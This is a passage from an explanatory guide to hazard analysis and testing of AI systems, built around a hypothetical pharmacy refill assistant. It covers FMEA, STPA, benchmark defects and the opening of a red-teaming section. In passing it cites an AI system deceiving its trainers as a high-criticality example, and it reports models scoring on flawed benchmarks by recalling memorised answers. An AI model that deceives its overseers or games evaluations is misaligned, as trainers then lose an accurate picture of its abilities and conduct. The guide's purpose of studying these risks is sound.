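| Risk priority number | 162 | 168 |

The overdose could kill someone, yet it ranks below the wasted journey because multiplication allows a high occurrence score to make up for a low severity score. The scores are also only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning.

Small disagreements about scores can change the order of the list. If someone raises the overdose's detection score from 9 to 10, its number becomes 180 and it moves to the top. If someone else trusts the parser and lowers the occurrence score from 2 to 1, the number falls to 81. The team has little basis for choosing between these scores, because it will learn how often the error occurs only after finding the bug.

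An extension called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) usually ranks failures by severity and probability. Multiplying those two scores would still put the overdose (9 × 2 = 18) below the wasted journey (3 × 7 = 21). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that deceives its trainers, where catastrophic severity and a low but non-zero probability produce an extreme criticality score. To produce that result, a ranking has to give severity extra weight. More simply, the pharmacy could examine every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and use the risk priority number only to order the rest.

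FMEA works best when people can say what each part does. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. One research scientist thought it very hard to divide a large model into functions because the boundaries between them no longer exist. Another said that some concerns are serious even though nobody knows whether they are 10% or 90% likely. At the pharmacy, the parser has one clear function and is easy to put in a table, but the language model is much harder to break down.

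### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can also happen when every component works as intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harm that arises from how people, software and organisations interact. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control over a system's behaviour. Mylius (2025) explains its four stages in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*.

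The team first identifies losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned would find unacceptable. For the pharmacy, these losses include injury to a patient, a patient going without medicine and the disclosure of someone's medical history. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to these losses in the worst circumstances. One hazard is that a patient has the wrong instructions for a medicine. The team reverses this hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the assistant must not give a patient the wrong instructions.

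Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, sends control actions, such as instructions, and receives feedback about their effects. The pharmacy's manager controls the assistant by approving new versions and deciding which questions it must pass to a pharmacist. The assistant controls how patients take their medicine by telling them the dose. The team may already notice a gap while drawing the diagram. For example, if pharmacists never see the assistant's answers, no feedback reaches the people most likely to recognise a wrong dose.

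The third stage examines how each control action could be unsafe. STPA has four categories, shown here for the action "tell the patient the dose":

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example at the pharmacy |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | A patient who has forgotten the dose gets no answer and guesses |
| The controller provides it and causes a hazard | The assistant says 15 mg when the prescription says 1.5 mg |
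| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant gives the old dose because the doctor's change has not yet reached the record |
| The action lasts for the wrong length of time | The assistant keeps repeating a temporary starting dose after the patient should have stopped taking it |

An engineer who thinks only about wrong numbers might miss the last two rows, where the parser and the model may both be working correctly.

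Finally, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. Common causes include missing feedback, a bad decision rule and a controller acting on incorrect information about what it controls. For the 15 mg answer, the record might belong to another patient, a supplier might have changed its units, or the parser might have misread the number. The team can require a range check on doses without knowing which of these will occur, though the check would miss a wrong dose that fell within the range.

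*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that reveals why the user is busy. Nobody attacks the agent, and both tools work correctly. An FMEA that examined the calendar and email tools separately could easily miss the problem.

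The researchers start with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. From that they derive a requirement for notification emails to leave out private reasons for a change unless the user authorises sharing them. They then turn the requirement into a data-flow rule, which a separate program can enforce by checking each email before the agent sends it. Depending on the rule, the program can block an action, require it, allow it or ask the user to confirm it.

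Doshi and colleagues also built a simplified mathematical model of the agent and used a program to search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings with the rules in place. The guarantee holds for the model they built and depends on the data being labeled correctly. If a real calendar marked the appointment as public, the rule would let it through.

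STPA does not estimate how likely a failure is, so it avoids the false precision of the risk priority number but helps less in deciding what to repair first. The pharmacy could use both methods. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because the way people and programs interact is often harder to change than a single component. If the design already exists, a team may find it easier to start with FMEA, which needs only a list of parts or steps.

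### The premortem

The premortem, associated with the psychologist Gary Klein, requires much less preparation. The leader describes the plan and asks everyone to imagine that it has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down possible reasons for the failure, without discussion. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have no more, and the team decides how to strengthen the plan.

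At the pharmacy, the leader might say that it is six months after release and a patient is in hospital because of one of the assistant's answers. The meeting should include people who did not build the software. Counter staff may know, for example, that one supplier's records are often hard to read, while the engineers may not. Having people write alone first also makes it easier for junior staff to raise doubts that their managers don't share.

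A premortem uses an imagined outcome to prompt ideas before an accident, whereas knowing the outcome of a real accident can produce hindsight bias. The study usually cited in support of premortems, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), examined the number and kinds of reasons people gave for events. It did not measure whether those reasons correctly predicted what would happen, so it does not show that a premortem makes forecasts more accurate. A longer list of reasons may still be useful if somebody checks it.

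### Trials on machine learning systems

The most direct comparison of FMEA and STPA on an AI product is a 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues, who applied both methods to a text-to-image tool. To learn how people build and use such tools, they ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight industry experts. They then analysed how developers prepare the training data and combine the image model with filters, and how a filmmaker might use the resulting tool.

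| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |

Both totals are 47, but the lists were not exhaustive and the counts do not show which method is better. With each method, the researchers found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups, a problem they had not seen discussed before. With STPA, they also found problems between teams, such as the people responsible for ethical requirements delivering them too late for engineers to build the necessary filters.

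Analyzing one stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, which suggests 60 to 72 hours for all six, excluding the interviews and workshops. Many companies can spare that much time. But Rismani and colleagues could check their results only against published discussions of similar systems, because the predicted failures had not happened. They also note that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and that an analyst who maps the system incorrectly will get an incomplete or inaccurate list.

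Two later case studies are more like the pharmacy case. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a Dutch system that warns clinicians about possible sepsis in premature babies and a Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. It also revisited image generation. A clinician makes the final decision about sepsis, but the insulin system is designed to act without a person approving each dose. The researchers concluded that the main steps of STPA work for AI, with changes to handle opaque models and complicated outputs. They judged the method mainly from their own experience of using it, so the study shows that such an analysis is possible but not how much harm it prevents.

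Some evidence that STPA helps in practice comes from ordinary software. Mylius reports that two Google engineers spent five months working part-time on an STPA of service reliability. The defects they found led to an estimate that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for such a small project, but the estimate is a judgement about what people would have noticed and repaired, so hindsight may have made the benefit seem more certain than it was.

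The methods are harder to apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Ziosi and colleagues explain that engineers developed many of them for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses its developer has not considered. Mylius found that some frontier companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. He applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside a company and concluded that it can reveal causes an unstructured discussion may miss. To test that claim, teams would need to analyse the same system with and without STPA.

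The practitioners in the 2022 interviews liked the structure of both methods but doubted that their companies would readily adopt them. One product manager thought companies would need to hire an entirely new type of person and change engineers' incentives. Others wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it. Rismani and colleagues collected first impressions in interviews that mostly lasted an hour, so these comments show what might discourage adoption, not what happens after a year of use.

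### Using language models to suggest harms

Language models can do some of the writing. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of research on automating FMEA, reports that the models speed up the work and suggest new failure modes, causes and effects. They are less reliable at scoring severity, occurrence and detection, so people still need to check the results. A one-point change in a score can reorder the whole table. If a model scores the pharmacy's overdose 2 for occurrence in one run and 3 in the next, the risk priority number rises from 162 to 243.

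*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to carry out an STPA. The model first writes the losses, hazards and control structure. The software then creates four blank spaces for every control action in the structure, one for each kind of unsafe control action. The model must fill each space or explain why that kind does not apply.

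This prevents the model from skipping a category, but it cannot correct an omission from the control structure. If the model left out the pharmacy's record suppliers, the software would create no spaces for them, and the finished analysis could have every space filled but contain nothing about record formats.

Across models from five companies, the tool found between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. Comparing the lists was difficult because different models used different words for the same thing. An early version of the comparison reported complete disagreement when two models had only given the controllers different names. A later version compared the words in each entry, but a method based on meaning produced a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher. Lists that look very different may therefore contain many of the same ideas.

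Tetteh and colleagues warn that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist and write requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". To reduce these errors, they gave the model 21 specific rules, including instructions not to invent evidence and to make each requirement measurable. On a set of prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the rules raised the model's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not improve the score. The test measured the tool's behaviour, so it does not show that the hazards the tool listed would occur in practice.

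Other tools help people think of harms without a full STPA. With AHA! (Buçinca et al., 2023), language models or online workers complete short fictional scenarios with possible harms. Farsight (Wang et al., 2024) shows developers news articles about related incidents as they build an application and helps them explore who might be affected. RiskRAG (Rao et al., 2025) retrieves information from existing documentation and recorded incidents to help developers describe a model's risks.

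For the pharmacy, AHA! might produce a story about a patient who follows the wrong instructions, while Farsight might show a report about another medical assistant. Either could prompt someone to ask how the software reads doses. But each suggestion takes time to review, and 40 variations on "the answer may be wrong" would be little more useful than one. A good test of such a tool would therefore count how many suggestions were new to the team and led to a design change, as well as the total.

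### The AI Model Risk Catalog

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined what developers write about possible harms. In July 2024 they collected the model cards on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. A model card describes a model, its intended uses and its limitations. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section about risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no substantive risk information. Most of those sections still had the template's request for developers to fill them in.

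Many risk sections were also copies. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections, less than 1% of all the cards. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract individual risks and then combined similar ones, which left 2,863 risks in the catalog. In a check of 50 cards, the model's extractions agreed with human annotations 90% of the time.

The researchers compared developers' concerns with the 967 risks in the MIT Risk Repository, which come from academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports and includes harm from deliberate misuse as well as from faults. The language model sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. When tested on risks that people had already classified, its category matched theirs 83% of the time.

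Developers concentrated on bias and toxic content, which made up 44% of the risks they mentioned, and on system safety, failures and limitations, which made up 37%. The corresponding shares of recorded incidents were 27% and 24%. These two largely technical categories therefore covered 51% of incidents. The other categories differed more between sources:

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
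|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers neglect malicious use and misinformation. The evidence is stronger for developers, at least on malicious use, where their share was 4%, compared with 22% in the incident database. The researchers' share was 17%, not much lower than the database's. Researchers also paid more attention to social and economic harms, which may develop slowly and attract less news coverage than a scam involving a fake video.

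These percentages do not measure how well anyone predicts harm. For the comparison, the researchers counted all 37,401 mentions of risk in the model cards, including repeats, so a warning about bias copied by thousands of people would count thousands of times. The developers' figures may therefore reflect the choices of a few authors whose cards became popular. News reports are also more likely to cover some kinds of incident than others, so a category's share of the database need not match its share of all harm.

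Model developers may also struggle to foresee some failures because they write model cards without having seen the products other people will build with their models. The maker of the pharmacy's language model could warn that it sometimes gives inaccurate medical information, but would have no reason to know about the parser or the suppliers' records. The pharmacy therefore needs its own analysis of the complete system.

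### What lists miss

A developer's risk category can match a recorded incident even if the developer did not foresee that incident. The system-safety category includes both an incident in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and a developer's warning about text longer than 128 tokens. Nobody could have prevented the warehouse accident by reading that warning.

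The pharmacy overdose shows the same problem. The model accurately repeated the wrong dose it received from the parser. A model card that warned about inaccurate answers would seem to have anticipated the overdose, but an engineer who took the warning seriously might spend weeks improving the model and leave the parser unchanged.

To measure foresight properly, researchers would need to save a team's list before release and compare it with the failures that followed. For each failure, they could check whether the list identified the harmful behaviour, the conditions that triggered it and the part that needed repair. An entry such as "The assistant states ten times the prescribed dose" would deserve credit for the behaviour even if it didn't mention misplaced decimal points. A general warning about accuracy would deserve much less. They would also need to count the warnings that never came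 true, since a team could otherwise improve its score by listing every harm it could imagine.

Lists can also create false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that a detailed set of risk categories may look complete even when there is little evidence behind it. Past incidents can help fill the gaps, but incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports and events that attract public attention. A team that looks only for familiar incidents may miss a failure nobody has reported, such as the interaction between Anthropic's old workaround and the compiler bug it was hiding.

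Systems also change after the team has made its list. A new record supplier could use a different format, and a new language model could respond differently to the same instructions. Rismani and colleagues advise teams to update both FMEA and STPA after significant changes, unexpected failures and near misses. At the pharmacy, this would mean reviewing the dose entries before accepting records from a new supplier, even if the assistant's code had not changed.

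Vague entries are difficult to use at any stage. Rao and colleagues found model cards with warnings such as "makes mistakes" and recommend that risk descriptions include the situation in which harm could occur. The pharmacy's testers can do little with "The assistant may be inaccurate", but they can check "The assistant states a different dose from the one on the prescription" with records from every supplier.

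## Testing for defects

An engineer tests software by running it on a chosen input and checking the output. With an AI system, checking the output can be the hardest part, because a question may have many acceptable answers, or one answer that the tester does not know. The pharmacy's testers face both difficulties, because the assistant can state a dose in many ways, and a tester cannot recognise a wrong dose without knowing what the doctor prescribed.

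### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester relies on to judge whether an output is right or wrong. According to *Retromorphic Testing* (2023), a detailed specification would ideally let a program check every output automatically. Many systems have no such specification, so developers check outputs by hand, which is slow. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) calls it the "oracle problem" when checking a test's result is extremely difficult or impossible. It also cites an argument that the only possible oracle for a machine learning system is the person who uses it. At the pharmacy, that person is a patient, who may have no way of knowing that the dose is wrong.

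People can disagree about what counts as correct. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's, much as OpenAI's labellers and researchers disagreed about copied summaries. But testers rarely need a complete specification, because they only have to know whether a particular test should pass on a particular version of the software. An oracle that can judge only some outputs is called a partial oracle.

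*Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* (2020) cites a survey that groups automated oracles into three types. A specified oracle comes from a written statement of what the program should do. A derived oracle comes from other evidence, such as the output of an earlier version. An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program because it checks for failures, such as crashes, that are wrong in almost any program.

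Some errors in a language model's text can also be spotted without knowing the right answer. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* examined 102 bugs that produced unexpected text. Of these, 36% produced garbled characters, 20% meaningless text, 17% outputs that varied even with randomness turned off, 15% text of abnormal length and 13% repetition. A program can search for most of these signs automatically, but a statement such as "Your dose is 15 mg" can be wrong without showing any of them.

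*Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) describes a problem similar to the pharmacy's. The testers could generate random inputs for a set of medical rules but did not know which result each rule should give. The paper suggests comparing the results with those of an earlier version or a second implementation, changing the input in a way that has a predictable effect and checking for that effect, or asking a language model to judge the results.

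### Unit tests and data validation

A unit test of the pharmacy's parser might check that a record containing "1.5 mg" produces the number 1.5 and the unit mg. Such tests run quickly, and a failure narrows the search to a small area of code. The pharmacy's developers might write 200 of them using the record formats they know, and all 200 might pass. A single record in the faulty format would expose the defect if its dose had a decimal point, but a record for 2 mg in that format would pass.

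In *The Foundation Cracks*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 7,748 test functions from two widely used libraries: Transformers, which provides code for running and training models, and vLLM, which serves them to users. About 40% relied on expected results that developers had written by hand. Jiang and colleagues doubt that this approach can keep up with the growing variety of ways people use the libraries.

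Data validation checks the data a program receives or produces for problems such as missing values, unknown units or numbers outside a permitted range. It is most effective against large errors. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* describes a bug that made a program treat microseconds as seconds, a millionfold error that even a crude limit could catch. The pharmacy's error is only tenfold, so if patients normally take between 1 and 20 mg of a drug, both 1.5 mg and 15 mg will pass the check. A pharmacist must also set limits for each drug and keep them current, and limits that are too strict will delay unusual but correct prescriptions.

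### Regression tests

After repairing a defect, engineers can keep a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new code, and rerun it whenever the software changes. The pharmacy would keep a record in the faulty format with a dose of 1.5 mg. The test should check only the dose in the output, because a language model may word the same answer differently each time. Each test takes little work, but the collection grows, and someone has to update it when the intended behaviour changes.

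Engineers can also compare a new version's output with the old version's without knowing whether either is right. This detects changes, but it treats existing defects as correct. If the pharmacy saved the assistant's current answers as the expected ones, some would contain the incorrect 15 mg, and those tests would fail when an engineer repaired the parser. The tool in *Production Monitoring to Improve Test Suites* generates tests from observations of a program in use. This quickly covers code that has no tests, but it can also record the program's mistakes as expected behavior.

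Developers often repair a defect without adding a test. In *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks, which are collections of ready-made code for building agents. Of the fixes, 181 (44%) came with a test. The share was 51% without the 54 documentation bugs, whose fixes never included a test. The code that connects a framework to language models had the most bugs, yet only 47% of its fixes came with a test, compared with 66% for the code that coordinates agents. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers lack good tools for imitating an outside model during a test.

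Some incidents end without a code change, which leaves no fix to test. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) found this in most of the serious incidents it examined, as did Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft. Such a failure does not get a regression test unless someone investigates it afterwards.

A test for a defect in one program can reveal the same defect in others. Zhang and colleagues selected 35 bugs and looked for them in the other frameworks, adapting the code that triggered them where necessary. They found 16, or 46%, in at least one other framework, either in the same form or as a close variant. They had chosen some of the 35 because they involved features the frameworks share, so a random sample would probably have given a lower figure. The pharmacy could do the same with its suppliers' record formats, testing all the others for each defect found in one.

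### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. Often the output should stay the same, as when a patient rephrases a question about a dose. Other changes should alter the output predictably. For example, doubling the number of tablets in a record should double the assistant's estimate of how long the supply will last. The tester does not need to know the right answer for either version of the input.

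At the pharmacy, a tester could take records that list a dose as "0.5 mg", rewrite it as "500 micrograms", and ask for the dose both times. The two amounts are equal, but in the faulty format the parser drops the decimal point, which turns 0.5 into 5 and leaves 500 unchanged.

| Record format | Answer for "0.5 mg" | Answer for "500 micrograms" | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any other supplier's | 0.5 mg | 500 micrograms | Passes |
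| The faulty one | 5 mg | 500 micrograms | Fails |

A thousand pairs of records in other formats would all pass. The test would also miss the defect if the tester rewrote the patient's question and left the record alone, because the assistant would give the same wrong dose both times.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a large trial of this method on language models. Researchers reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a change to the input should affect the output. They turned 36 of these into automatic tests for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tests failed 18% of the time on average, and up to 80% for individual relations. The underlying study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reports a total of 561,297 groups of test runs across four language tasks.

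Some of the failures were false alarms, so the 18% is not the models' error rate. False alarms occur because a small change in wording can change the meaning. "Can I take it tonight?" and "Should I take it tonight?" may deserve different answers. If 18% of all the groups failed, someone would have to sort through about 100,000 results. Newer models may make fewer real mistakes, but the ambiguity of language will still cause false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* adds that a failure does not lead an engineer to a particular line of code, since the cause may lie in the model's parameters.

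*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys work that extends metamorphic testing to conversations, agents and systems that look up documents. Researchers also use language models to propose relations and write the tests. This could reduce the work involved, but a model could propose the pharmacy's most useful test only if someone had told it about the suppliers' formats.

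### Differential tests

In a differential test, two implementations process the same input and the tester compares their outputs. A disagreement usually means at least one is wrong. The pharmacy could read each dose from the original record with the supplier's own viewing software and compare it with the assistant's answer. This would expose the fault wherever a record in the faulty format contained a decimal dose, even if nobody suspected decimal points or knew which supplier was responsible.

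The pharmacy could also run this test on its archive before release. If the error were as common there as in conversations, a check of 200,000 records would find about ten wrong doses. The main drawback is that someone must obtain and maintain a second implementation. The test also misses any mistake that both implementations share. For instance, the viewer might use the same faulty code as the parser, or the supplier might have recorded the wrong dose.

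Serving software suits this method because a slower, simpler program can often run the same model. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in vLLM that lowered the Gemma 3 model's score on HellaSwag, a reading and common-sense test, by nearly 30% without any error message. Developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. In one example, the model had to total a food order. In Transformers, it correctly added $15, $3 and $2 and reached $29 after the fee and tip. In vLLM, it worked out the same three prices but then added $15 three times and gave a total of $100.

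Finding the component responsible is difficult because even correct programs round numbers differently. Gu and colleagues therefore compare each component's error with the ordinary rounding error of the reference program:

error ratio = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε)

Here X_T is the output of the program under test, X_R is the reference program's output at the same low precision, and Y_R is the reference program's output at full precision. The double bars measure the size of a difference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If rounding alone gives the reference an error of 0.02, the ratio is about 1 when the tested program's error is also 0.02, and about 25 when it is 0.5. The diagnostic tool Ekka uses a language model to match the components of the two programs, then looks for the first component where the ratio rises and stays high.

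On a set of real bugs, Ekka's first diagnosis was right 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 a case. It needs prompts that already produce bad output, so it helps engineers locate a defect that somebody has noticed. Noticing the defect still requires a comparison on the right inputs. For example, comparing the approximate and exact calculations would have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug only under the settings that triggered it.

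### Testing the model and the whole application

A behavioural evaluation gives a model a set of questions or tasks and scores its answers. It can reveal tendencies that no unit test would find, such as flattering users or inventing medical advice. People have to write the questions and decide how to grade the answers, and a large evaluation can be expensive to run.

The pharmacy's model would do well on such an evaluation because it accurately repeats whatever dose the parser gives it. A second language model grading the answer would also mark it correct if it had only the parser's output. The grader would need the original record to catch the error.

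An end-to-end test runs the complete application. The pharmacy would create a fictional patient, send in a record as a supplier would, ask a question and check the final answer. This can catch faults in the configuration and in the connections between components, which tests of separate parts may miss. But it is slow, each run may need several calls to a paid model, and a failure doesn't show which component caused it. The test would find the missing decimal point only if the fictional patient's record had the faulty format and a decimal dose. If the team typed the record straight into its own database, the test might bypass the parser.

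Many published benchmarks for agents are end-to-end tests. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, point out that these benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its task, but not how much of the agent's own code runs during the task. An agent can therefore score highly while large parts of its code remain untested.

### Studies of defects in AI software

Several recent studies have classified defects in the software around language models. To make the studies roughly comparable, the last column of the table combines categories such as wrong output, ignored settings and steps in the wrong order. It leaves out slow performance and programs that stop responding.

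| Study | Software | Bugs | Commonest type of cause | Crashes | Wrong behaviour without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* | Five serving programs | 929 | Faulty implementation of functions, 41% | 65% | 26% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Transformers and vLLM | 313 | API misuse, 32% in one library and 48% in the other | 57% and 47% | 37% and 43% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five agent frameworks | 409 | General programming mistakes, 52% | 54% | 28% |

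An API, or application programming interface, is the set of rules by which one piece of software calls another. Misusing one can be as simple as passing the wrong parameter. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) traced several different symptoms in agent frameworks to API-related causes.

The studies define silent errors differently. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* classified only 1% of symptoms as silent errors, but it counted wrong output separately, at 13%. The table uses a broader measure, wrong behaviour without a crash, which covers between about a quarter and two-fifths of the bugs. Some of those failures may still have produced an error message.

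The true share of silent failures is probably higher. Researchers found these bugs through public reports and repairs, and people are more likely to report a program that stops than a slightly wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude silent failures and other failures that nobody reported.

Gu and colleagues searched for silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, a similar program. They found 90, of which developers had resolved 70. The most common symptom among those 70 was a lower score on standard tests (44%). The causes were spread across the software, with 31% in the serving program's general logic, 26% in the code or settings for a particular model, and 25% in low-level calculations. The other 19% came from rounding, with no mistake in the logic. An engineer who sees a low score therefore has little idea where to look. In about half the cases, developers had compared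 the software with another program, which is differential testing by hand.

Many bugs appear only in particular configurations. Of the 273 bugs whose triggers Zhang and colleagues had enough detail to study, 92% involved a specific setting or component. For example, one framework sent several sets of standing instructions to a Gemini model, which responded only to the last set. The fix merged the sets into one. Testing the framework with a model that accepted several sets would not have revealed the bug.

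Jiang and colleagues also ran the libraries' existing tests against the bugs they had collected, and the tests missed most of them. In 42% of the missed cases the tests lacked a suitable input, in 32% no test ran the faulty code, and in 26% the check on the result was too weak. The pharmacy's defect belongs to the first group because the developers tested the parser but never gave it a record that would trigger the defect.

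### Defects in benchmarks

Tests are software and can contain defects too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from public projects. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 to remove faulty problems from an earlier one. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

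Many faults remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject working solutions, although its breakdown also counts flaws in the problem descriptions.

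| Flaw | Share of audited problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests demand features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One problem was to improve diagrams of a program's structure. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but the description didn't mention that name, so a model that chose another name would fail. Another problem came from a change that had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests checked all three even though the description mentioned only one.

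The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. The audit did not examine 362 of the benchmark's problems, and these may have different defects, such as tests that accept wrong solutions.

Models had also seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them had a defective test that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention, so memory was more useful than programming skill. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

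OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. Because the detailed review covered only those 286 tasks, it would have missed any defect that the filter missed.

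Some of these tests were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers chose weak test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

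An oracle can be wrong even in mathematics, where many problems have a single correct answer. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the June revision, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The revision affected 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest group.

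These defects affect comparisons between models as well as individual scores. If the tests wrongly reject good solutions to 16% of the problems, a model that solves everything correctly will score 84%, and a model that has memorised the expected answers may score higher. Before relying on a benchmark, a team can read a sample of the failures and have someone solve those problems independently. It should also read some of the passes, because checking only the failures will miss tests that are too lenient.

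### Signs of false comfort

A large number of passing tests can give a team too much confidence. One common measure of testing is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. A line counts as covered even if no test checks its result. An end-to-end test might run every line of the pharmacy's parser and check only that the assistant replied.

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and reruns the tests after each one. The mutation score is the share of these changes that make at least one test fail.

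Xiong and colleagues used both measures on ten popular agent systems. They focused on code that handles the output of a language model, such as code that selects an agent's next tool. On average, the developers' tests ran 44% of the lines in this code and caught 34% of the artificial faults. Even in the best-tested system, Kimi Code, the tests ran 93% of the lines but caught only 71% of the faults.

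The gaps hid real bugs. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes tests for this part of an agent, and it found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the systems. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. In a separate trial on 250 past bugs, the tool detected only 43, though the best competing tool detected 2.

Testing only ordinary requests is another warning sign. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found few tests for extreme inputs, deliberate attacks or failures that develop over several uses of a tool. The study shows which tests and safeguards a project had, but not whether they worked after release.

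The pharmacy could check its own tests by making the parser drop every decimal point in a trial copy of the software. If the tests still passed, none of them was checking decimal doses properly. But the 200 unit tests described earlier would probably catch this fault, because it would affect the formats they already cover. The mutation score would then look good even though the real defect remained. The pharmacy would also need to list every record format it receives and confirm that the tests include a decimal dose in each one.

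## Red-teaming and flaw reports from outsiders

Red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail, takes its name from military exercises. By the 1960s, the US military used the term for teams that played the Soviet Union, while a blue team played the United States (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security specialists adopted the practice, and AI companies learned it from them. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew about red-teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

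People outside any organised exercise find defects too. Some companies pay for their reports, but many outsiders do not know where to send one.

### How a red team works

The organisers first decide which version of the system the team will examine, which safeguards will be on, and what harm the team will look for. Feffer and colleagues have written a list of questions for red teams and recommend deciding at this stage what would count as success and how much risk is acceptable. At the hypothetical pharmacy, the team might examine a complete copy of the refill assistant with fictional patients, looking for flaws that could lead a patient to take the wrong dose or see somebody else's record.

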